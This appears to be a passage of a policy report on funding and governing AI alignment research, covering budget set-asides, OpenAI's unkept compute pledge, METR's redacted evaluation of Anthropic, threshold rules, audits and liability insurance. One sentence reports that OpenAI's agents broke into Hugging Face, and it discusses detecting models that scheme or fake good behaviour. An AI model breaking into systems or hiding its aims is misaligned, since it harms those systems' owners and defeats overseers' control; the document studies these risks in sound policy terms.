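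Even people who are very worried about AI don't all want more technical research. In the February 2026 poll, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing misaligned AI takeover, though those who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards putting in more. Respondents leaned strongly towards spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Some may have thought it already had enough money compared with policy work, or that it lacked skilled people more than funds. It was also unclear from the poll whether the total budget could grow.

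The case that alignment is neglected was stronger in 2022, when 1% of conference papers were about safety, than it is now. The available evidence suggests that safety research is growing quickly with little direct funding from donors, but that work on scheming and control is still very small. More spending on those two topics looks worthwhile unless it would achieve almost nothing. Judging that requires an estimate of how much research could reduce these risks, which paper counts don't measure.

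### What data would settle it

The first step would be to check the classifier by hand. With the publication years hidden, two researchers could read a random sample of several hundred papers that it labelled as safety and a larger sample that it did not. They could also judge whether a company would probably have paid for each project even if nobody were concerned about catastrophe. If the number of labelled papers that weren't about safety rose sharply after 2022, part of the growth would be due to a change in vocabulary.

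Surveys could link what researchers believe to what they do. AI Impacts could ask respondents how many hours they spent on safety in the past year, then ask the same people again two years later. If those who raised their estimate of the risk were no more likely to move into safety work than those who lowered it, persuading researchers that the danger is serious would do little to shift the field toward safety work.

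Researchers could use the FTX collapse to measure the effect of philanthropy. Some applicants received their whole grant, while others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, lost money they had expected. If both groups published about as much safety research over the next three years, the grants probably made little difference. The effect of the 2026 incidents will be easier to study because most of the relevant papers don't exist yet. Researchers could compare 2027 submissions on monitoring and control with submissions on unrelated topics, and include rejected papers so that a change in reviewers' tastes isn't mistaken for a change in effort.

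The largest gap in the evidence is about work inside the companies. Outsiders would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each company gives to safety research, and how much of that research it expects to use in products. To estimate addressability, they would also need results from tests of how often a system misbehaves before and after a safety method is applied, including in situations its developers hadn't prepared it for. If a method worked only in familiar tests, doubling the number of papers about it would probably do little to lower the risk.

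## Reserving money and people for alignment research

If companies have little reason to pay for work on scheming and control, someone else can reserve money for it, as NASA's separate budget line did for asteroid searches. A reserve can be a fixed share of a larger budget or a sum that a government or donor commits to the subject. It adds effort only if it pays for work that would not have happened otherwise and enough people are able to do that work.

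### The genome project's fixed share

The best-documented example of reserving a fixed share of a science budget is the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its planners worried that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to discriminate against people. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at NIH, announced that part of its budget would pay for research on such ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share began at 3% of NIH's genome budget and reached 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, reserved 3%.

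Funding set as a percentage of a budget grows with that budget, so supporters don't have to win the argument for it again each year. NIH's ELSI spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23 million in 2021. But the legal minimum also worked much like a maximum, with the share staying between 5.1% and 5.4% from 2018 to 2021.

A panel of eight experts reviewed the first decade, when the two agencies spent $76 million on more than 285 projects. Its findings, in NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), were mostly favourable, crediting the money with creating a new field of research. Early projects did little more than identify issues, but later ones influenced state privacy laws and the care of people with a genetic risk of cancer. The panel also found many surveys and clinical studies but few legal, philosophical or economic analyses, and thought the length of NIH's standard application form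 might be partly to blame. The agencies could not effectively track what a grant produced after it ended, which made it hard to judge what the spending had achieved.

ELSI research later contributed to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. Congress and the court might have acted without it, but Dolan and colleagues point out that before 1990 policymakers had almost no literature to use on the social effects of a new technology.

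The programme's advisory group was less secure than its funding. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics, and Lori Andrews, who chaired the group, resigned in protest. The other members resigned after an official evaluation proposed replacing the group, and later groups had a narrower role. Collins denied silencing anyone and said the group had never been an independent commission. Andrews also reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

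An AI company could spend the promised share of its budget on safety while steering the money away from research that might delay a product. To prevent this, the people who choose the safety projects would need some independence from those who run the rest of the budget.

### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known proposal for AI is far larger than 5%. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications at the time were about safety. The 25 authors included several of the field's most eminent researchers, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

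They gave no calculation for the figure of a third, saying only that it is comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They would also count a very broad range of work, including not only overseeing systems that are better than people at a task and detecting systems that fake good behaviour, but also reducing bias, making systems more robust and defending against misuse. A company could fill much of its third with work it already does to improve its products, and still spend almost nothing on research into scheming.

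Even a much smaller quota can add less safety research than it seems to. Suppose a company with a $1 billion research budget must spend 10%, or $100 million, on safety. If managers meet half of that by relabelling existing work, $50 million goes to genuine safety research. If the company was already spending $30 million on such research, the quota has added only $20 million.

Another difficulty arises if the budget grows faster than the number of trained researchers. Suppose the budget doubles every year, half the reserve is still relabelled work, and each trained researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing. The company starts with 100 such researchers, and their number grows by 26% a year, about as fast as the number of technical safety researchers grew between 2022 and 2025.

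| Year | Research budget | 10% reserve | Left after relabelling | What trained researchers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1 | $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $63 million |
| 2 | $4 billion | $400 million | $200 million | $79 million |
| 3 | $8 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $100 million |

After three years, trained safety researchers use 1.25% of the budget, though the quota is still 10%. The company could hire from its rivals, but if they all have the same quota, they will mostly bid up one another's salaries. It could also spend the other $300 million on bigger experiments or on people with less training. Some of that spending would be useful, but probably much less so per dollar than the first $50 million.

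### How much relabelling to expect

Critics of quotas say that managers will always find a way to count existing work toward them. AIDS funding at NIH provides some evidence of this. From the early 1990s, NIH spent 10% of its budget on the disease, or about $3 billion a year by 2015. Because each institute had to spend an AIDS allocation every year, some stretched the definition of HIV research and others relaxed their standards, according to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*. Some scientists didn't even know that AIDS money paid for their work.

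When NIH checked 832 outside grants that were due for renewal, it rated 242 of them (29%), which made up 16% of the money, as low priority. These included basic immunology and studies of pathogens that don't appear alongside HIV. The figures are only a rough guide to relabelling, because NIH had published the priorities just four months earlier and basic immunology may well help HIV research. Still, they suggest that most of the money reserved for a subject can go to that subject, even after two decades of pressure to spend it.

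AI companies may do worse than NIH because their accounts are private and the same experiment can make a system both safer and more useful. Raising the quota to 20% to get a true 10% might not help, since managers could relabel more work to fill it. A better remedy is to count only spending above an earlier baseline and have outsiders classify a random sample of projects without knowing which ones the company counted. A narrow definition of alignment research also helps, though it can exclude valuable borderline work.

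### OpenAI's computing pledge

Computing power can be as scarce as money in AI research, so a company can reserve that instead. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's alignment team never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team's computing came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members, and did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%,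 according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving the team 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

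Several sources also said the team lost its main advocate when its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive in November 2023. Another source said the shortages had begun earlier. In either case, the team depended on executives who had other uses for the same chips. The genome project's share had a legal minimum and a published budget, so outsiders could check it. For outsiders to check a computing pledge, it would need a stated total, a yearly schedule and someone outside the company with access to the usage records.

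### Public programmes

Governments can avoid some of these problems by paying researchers outside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 it had raised the total to £27 million and chosen the first 60 projects (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed those proposals.

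The rules on subject are much tighter than those in the one-third proposal. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. The rules on discipline are loose. In one project, economists from Yale and MIT are working on how to design incentives and memory for AI systems, and in another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Moving scientists far from their subject is expensive, so it makes sense to let them bring their existing methods.

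Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. In early December 2026 they were less than ten months old, so it was too soon to judge the research. The number of applications is evidence of demand for funding but doesn't measure progress on alignment.

Continuity of funding is already a problem. The AI Security Institute had said a second round would open in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor can't promise a doctoral student four years of work on that basis. The fund also relies partly on the companies whose systems it is meant to make safer. About a fifth of the money, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, which announced the gift as $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

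ARIA, the British agency that funds work on climate tipping points, has taken a more directed approach with its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's teams, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, include specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. Concentrating on a few related methods lets teams build on one another's work, but more of the money is wasted if those methods don't work on the most capable systems.

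### One dominant donor

Private money now far exceeds these public sums. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These figures cover more than alignment research, which partly explains why they are so much larger than the totals in public grant records.

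A single large donor can act quickly. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, took six weeks. The Alignment Project, with less than a quarter of that money in total, took about seven months to choose its first projects.

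The drawback of this speed is that a few people's judgement now shapes much of the field. If they underrate an approach, its supporters have few other places to apply, and researchers have reason to propose what they think the foundation wants. Some of the money also redirects existing effort instead of adding to it. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute when the Alignment Project began, and some of his co-founders came from the institute's alignment team.

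Donors' wealth also depends on the industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes this projection as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A commenter suggested that safety money would matter less in that case. That may be true if AI progress slowed too, but research groups would still have to lay off people they might need when it sped up again.

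The same few donors also support many of the organizations that test AI systems. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these organizations are too intertwined with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism to count as independent. Overlapping careers don't make a finding wrong, and few people outside this network yet have the skills to do the testing. But researchers would find it easier to publish results that one funder disliked if the field had several unrelated funders.

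### Fixed shares and shares that follow the risk

The AIDS quota also failed because it grew with NIH's budget even as treatments improved and death rates fell. By 2015, Collins no longer thought it defensible. amfAR's *Lifting All Boats* estimates that HIV research received $600 million less over the four years from 2014 because Congress had dropped the 10% instruction. amfAR, which campaigns for this research, considers that a loss, but the money could go to diseases that had come to cause more harm.

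Tying the share to the estimated risk would avoid this in principle, but for AI it is hard to decide whose estimate to use. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so a budget proportional to the estimate could change eightfold depending on which group was asked. Companies that had to pay would also have a reason to favour low estimates, and safety researchers would have a reason to favour high ones.

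The right share of money and people to reserve for alignment research also depends on how much the research can reduce the risk. If researchers discovered that alignment was harder than they had thought, the risk would rise but each dollar might achieve less, so the right share could go up or down. If their work made AI safer, a share tied to the remaining risk would fall, even if keeping AI safe required continuing the work.

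*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to fixing a share early. It presents a mathematical model of a company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. In the model, someone who must choose a constant safety share before knowing how productive the research will be does almost as well as someone who knows, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. That exception matters because the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, as Gan acknowledges.

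In the model, it is also better to spend a larger share early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Moving computing from customers to safety on such a schedule lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model does not include a shortage of trained researchers, which could limit what early spending achieves.

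A sensible compromise would be to guarantee a minimum for long enough to train people, and to review any funding above it every year or two. A funder might guarantee 5% for ten years and add up to 10% more as evidence came in about the danger and the usefulness of research. Cuts should be slower than increases, because a dismissed team is hard to reassemble. Funders could still argue over the additional money, but the field would no longer close because of a low estimate in one year.

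### Whether money can buy good problems

Some researchers doubt that alignment research is short of money. They think it lacks well-defined problems, so a large reserve would mainly produce easy variations on existing papers. The first decade of ELSI research partly supports this view, since the money went disproportionately to standard survey and clinical methods. But early projects that only identified issues gave later researchers something to work on, which is a reason for optimism. The review panel advised offering smaller, more flexible grants for exploratory and theoretical work. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes, which pay for a solution without requiring the funder to know in advance who will find it.

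Coefficient Giving reports the opposite shortage, with more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that staff time is the main limit on its growth. It has an interest in believing its opportunities are good, but the Alignment Project also turned away more than 90% of applicants. Many of those proposals were presumably weak. If reviewers scored every proposal against a fixed standard and published how many good ones went unfunded, other donors could see whether more money would help.

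Funders can also make payment depend on whether an organization can use the money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. A public reserve could similarly let agencies carry unspent money into the next year, which would remove the pressure that led NIH's institutes to stretch their definitions.

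Resolution hopes to ease the shortage of people by having AI systems do part of the research. It is concentrating on theory partly because proofs are easier to check than open-ended experiments. If this works, the table's assumption of $500,000 per researcher will be far too low, and a small team could make good use of a much larger budget. Extra money would help less with questions whose answers nobody can reliably check, such as whether a system that behaves well is hiding its aims. Those questions would still need experienced people.

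## Independent assessment, threshold rules and liability

Matching a budget to a risk requires a risk estimate from people who neither pay nor receive the money. It also requires a rule for responding to the estimate, because a company or government can read an alarming one and change nothing. Expert panels, outside evaluators, safety thresholds and compulsory insurance each meet part of this need.

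### Standing panels of experts

AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text, which a team of more than 30 people wrote. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Canada chose its chief science adviser, according to the panel's list of members. The panel can only advise, so governments can't negotiate away phrases they dislike. India and Saudi Arabia tried to do that with the IPCC's chapter on unlikely but severe climate events.

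The writers still have ties to interested parties. The British government's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. The team also includes people who disagree strongly. Kapoor and Bommasani, who regard alignment as only one defence among many, helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan advised on it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried about losing control of AI. Nobody has to endorse the whole text, and under the project's procedures, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. This makes it easier to keep a minority view in the text than it is under the IPCC's consensus rules.

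The 2026 edition added forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. But its executive summary describes slower, steady and dramatically faster AI progress by 2030 as all plausible, and gives no probabilities. A funder needs those probabilities because the overall risk depends on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities, a 20% chance of rapid progress would put the overall risk at about 1.8%, and a 60% chance would put it at 3.4%.

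The United Nations has set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and will report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects on society, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, who discuss the panel's work with the assembly up to twice a year.

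This arrangement gives many more countries a reason to trust the panel, but also more opportunities to put pressure on it. The panel's subject is broader too, so its members have to divide their time among alignment, jobs, development and human rights.

Either body could make its disagreements more useful by asking each member for a probability and publishing all the answers. Suppose 30 of the UN panel's 40 members put a risk at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.75%, so a funder who spends in proportion to expected loss would spend nearly six times as much using the mean. If the panel published only an agreed phrase such as "low but not negligible", the funder wouldn't know there was a choice between the two figures.

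Yearly reports are slow for a field that changes from month to month. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the 2026 edition appeared. The reports also rely on existing research, while much of the best evidence about new systems stays inside the companies that build them.

### Outside access to company evidence

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had some of the best access to that evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment problems before more capable systems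 arrive.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. A combined index of many benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

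METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept control of its conclusions but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

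Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger if rivals used it. But the method is also a valuable trade secret, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. One remedy would be to let a government institute read the full version and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

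The access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it added that a factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

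METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. It can also afford to refuse company money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its past work is also some evidence of independence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic still let the evaluators in three months later. A company with more to hide could refuse, and METR could not make it cooperate. Biology's new review body has a milder form of this problem because it depends on researchers to declare their own risky work.

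### How a company threshold works

An evaluator's finding changes little unless someone has to act on it. A threshold rule creates that duty in advance. For example, NASA must inform the White House when an asteroid has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. AI companies put similar rules in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

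*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's framework. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The second also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

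The rule measures the models' progress because researchers' productivity is a poor guide to it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to write may wait weeks for computing power, and may then fail.

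On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The framework allows this because it applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling.

Acting on expectations avoids the delay of waiting for benchmarks to confirm a change. Suppose the pace of research doubles today, the resulting models take six months to reach the benchmarks, and analysts need another six months of scores to tell a new trend from chance. By the time they confirm the change, the company has made two years of progress at the old rate. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

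Expectations are also much harder for outsiders to check. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Anthropic wrote the rule, collected the evidence and decided that it had met the threshold. Because this finding brought Anthropic extra duties, it is more credible than a similar finding that it was safe to continue.

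Those duties mostly concern monitoring and security. Anthropic plans to record critical activity in AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour, whether by staff or by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of alignment and risk reports that outsiders will review. Zinner's account of these plans includes neither a pause nor a minimum budget for alignment research. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

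### Thresholds that trigger alignment research

A threshold could require more alignment research as well as more safeguards. If capabilities improve faster, alignment researchers have less time before each new level of danger, unless AI speeds up their work equally. Let N be the number of alignment researchers a company considered sufficient at the old pace, c the factor by which capability progress has accelerated, and a the factor by which each alignment researcher has become more productive. To get the same amount of alignment work done before the same level of capability arrives, the company needs

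N × c ÷ a researchers.

If the company starts with 100 alignment researchers, capabilities begin to improve twice as fast, and each researcher becomes 25% more productive, the company needs 160 researchers, assuming that the work done is proportional to their number. With diminishing returns, it would need more. If it could find only 130, it could still comply by limiting capability progress to about 1.6 times the old pace.

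A graded rule also avoids arguments over tiny differences. A measured acceleration of 1.97 triggers no duties under a single threshold of two, but under the formula it requires 158 researchers instead of 160. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would still give a wide range, from 120 to 224 researchers, but a measurement error would change staffing proportionately instead of determining whether a company has full duties or none.

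The company also needs to show that the extra people achieve something. Anthropic already uses a suitable format for another of its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 promise to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October, after comparing the two sets of results for biological weapons.

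An alignment goal could also have a deadline and a test. Outside researchers might train 50 models, give half of them a hidden aim, and ask the company's team to classify at least 45 correctly within nine months. Success would be better evidence than a count of papers or staff, but it would not prove that the team could detect an aim that arose by accident, which might look quite different from a planted one.

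A costly duty gives companies a reason to conclude that they haven't reached the threshold that triggers it, so someone else should measure whether they have. The duty should also take effect early, because new researchers take years to train.

### Audits of whether companies keep their promises

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring independent audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an auditor annually from January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. This partly fixes the problem METR faced, since the company can impose confidentiality rules but can't withhold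 necessary evidence.

The auditor has a narrow job, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as auditing compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. An auditor can therefore find that a company broke its promises, but may have little basis for objecting if the promises were weak. A company with demanding thresholds has more ways to fail an audit than one with vague thresholds, which could discourage companies from making precise commitments. Legislators could counter this by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, including a staffing rule like the one above.

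The auditor also depends on the company for its fee and next year's contract. Legislators could reduce this conflict by having a state agency assign auditors and collect the fees. Penalties are small, too. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, and it rises to $3 million for later violations. Bad publicity may matter more to a large company than either fine.

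The first audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old rate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state laws regulating AI developers. Congress could still override the state law with a federal one before the audits begin.

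### Making risky work carry insurance

Liability makes the people who take a risk pay for the harm it causes. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a research site in England, led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that a specific party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

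*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed adding the price of such risks to the cost of a research grant. Governments could make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Or a public body could estimate the risk and charge a fee. Risk specialists would estimate the danger, and scientists would still decide whether the research was worth its full cost.

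Suppose a project has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $100 million a year.

An insurer would have to charge at least that much, plus its running costs and a return for its investors. A project that now needs a $5 million annual grant would have to be worth at least $105 million a year. Researchers could lower the premium by choosing a safer method, so they would have a reason to look for one before applying.

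Critics object that insurers can't price events that have never happened. Farquhar and colleagues reply that insurers already cover terrorism and cyberattacks, whose probabilities are very uncertain. They also think an explicit estimate is better than the implicit one a funder makes by charging nothing for the risk. But insurers have many past cyberattacks to learn from, and the dispute over influenza research shows how far apart estimates can be without good data. For an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage, Lipsitch and Inglesby's probability estimates imply a premium of $100 million to $1 billion per laboratory each year, while Fouchier's estimate implies about $30 at most.

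Competition between insurers won't necessarily produce the right price. The company with the lowest estimate of the risk wins the contract, and that estimate is often too low, which economists call the winner's curse. Experienced insurers charge more to allow for it. An insurer may also care little about accuracy if a disaster large enough to trigger the policy would bankrupt it anyway.

One objection is that nobody could pay. To guarantee $1 trillion, an insurer would need investors to put that much money at risk. If they asked for even 1% a year in return, the premium would be $10 billion, or 100 times the expected damage. Lawmakers could cap liability at $10 billion, but then the expected payout would be only $1 million a year, and the laboratory would bear just 1% of the cost it imposes on others.

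Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, and they now share responsibility for more than $10 billion of further damage. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this compromise doesn't require operators to set the money aside in advance, so a large accident could strain the whole industry at once. They suggest catastrophe bonds, where investors put up money beforehand and lose it if the disaster happens. For damage beyond any cap, a government could charge the laboratory the remaining $99 million a year as a fee. Regulators would still have to limit the most extreme risks.

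Insurance could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, since a report might raise their premiums. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. That would protect reporting, but premiums would then take longer to reflect the best evidence about a laboratory's safety.

Mid-range AI risks are harder still to insure. A 5% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 0.51% a year. For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the fair premium for the whole industry would be about $510 billion a year, or more than 1.6% of US GDP. Charging that much would probably amount to a ban on the most advanced systems. At the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from the 2022 tournament, the same calculation gives about $5 billion a year, which the largest companies could probably afford. If AI caused human extinction, nobody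 would be left to compensate, so a premium could work only by discouraging companies from taking the risk or by funding efforts to reduce it.

Two proposals would use the money that way. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) recommends that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge AI companies according to their risk and spend the revenue on safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that companies could be required to join a shared insurance pool, which would have a reason to fund research that benefits them all. If a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $50 million, no company would pay for it alone, but a pool of all five would gain a net $150 million. The pool would probably neglect research whose main benefit was preventing losses above its liability cap, and that could include much of the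 work on scheming and control.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Independence | Speed | Resistance to politics | Need for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Writers of the AI Safety Report control its text; states appoint the UN panel | About a year per report | Moderate, since governments support both | Low if they publish the disagreement |
| Voluntary outside access | Evaluators control conclusions, companies control evidence | Months | Strong against governments, weak against companies | Low for measuring progress |
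| Compulsory audits | Companies hire the auditor but must open their records | Yearly, from 2028 in Illinois | Legislators can repeal or override the law | Low for checking compliance |
| Company thresholds | Weak | Fast if companies act on expectations | Companies can rewrite their own rules | Mostly when choosing the threshold |
| Insurance or risk fees | Strong if insurers bear the losses | Slow to set up, then continuous | Industry can lobby for low caps and fees | High |

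Thresholds can reduce arguments about probability because people can agree on a response before they know whom it will affect. Two companies might accept a rule that whichever doubles its pace must expand its alignment team, even if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%. Once one company doubles its pace, it has a reason to argue for a higher threshold. It can make that change itself under a voluntary framework, but it would have to persuade legislators to change a legal minimum.

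Lawmakers could combine several of these designs without waiting for agreement on the risk. They could require each large developer to set a graded threshold for alignment staffing, let an evaluator with full access measure the acceleration, and have the annual auditor check the hiring. The evaluator would need the right to publish its estimate, even if its evidence stayed confidential. Otherwise a company could redact the figure that determined how many researchers it had to hire.
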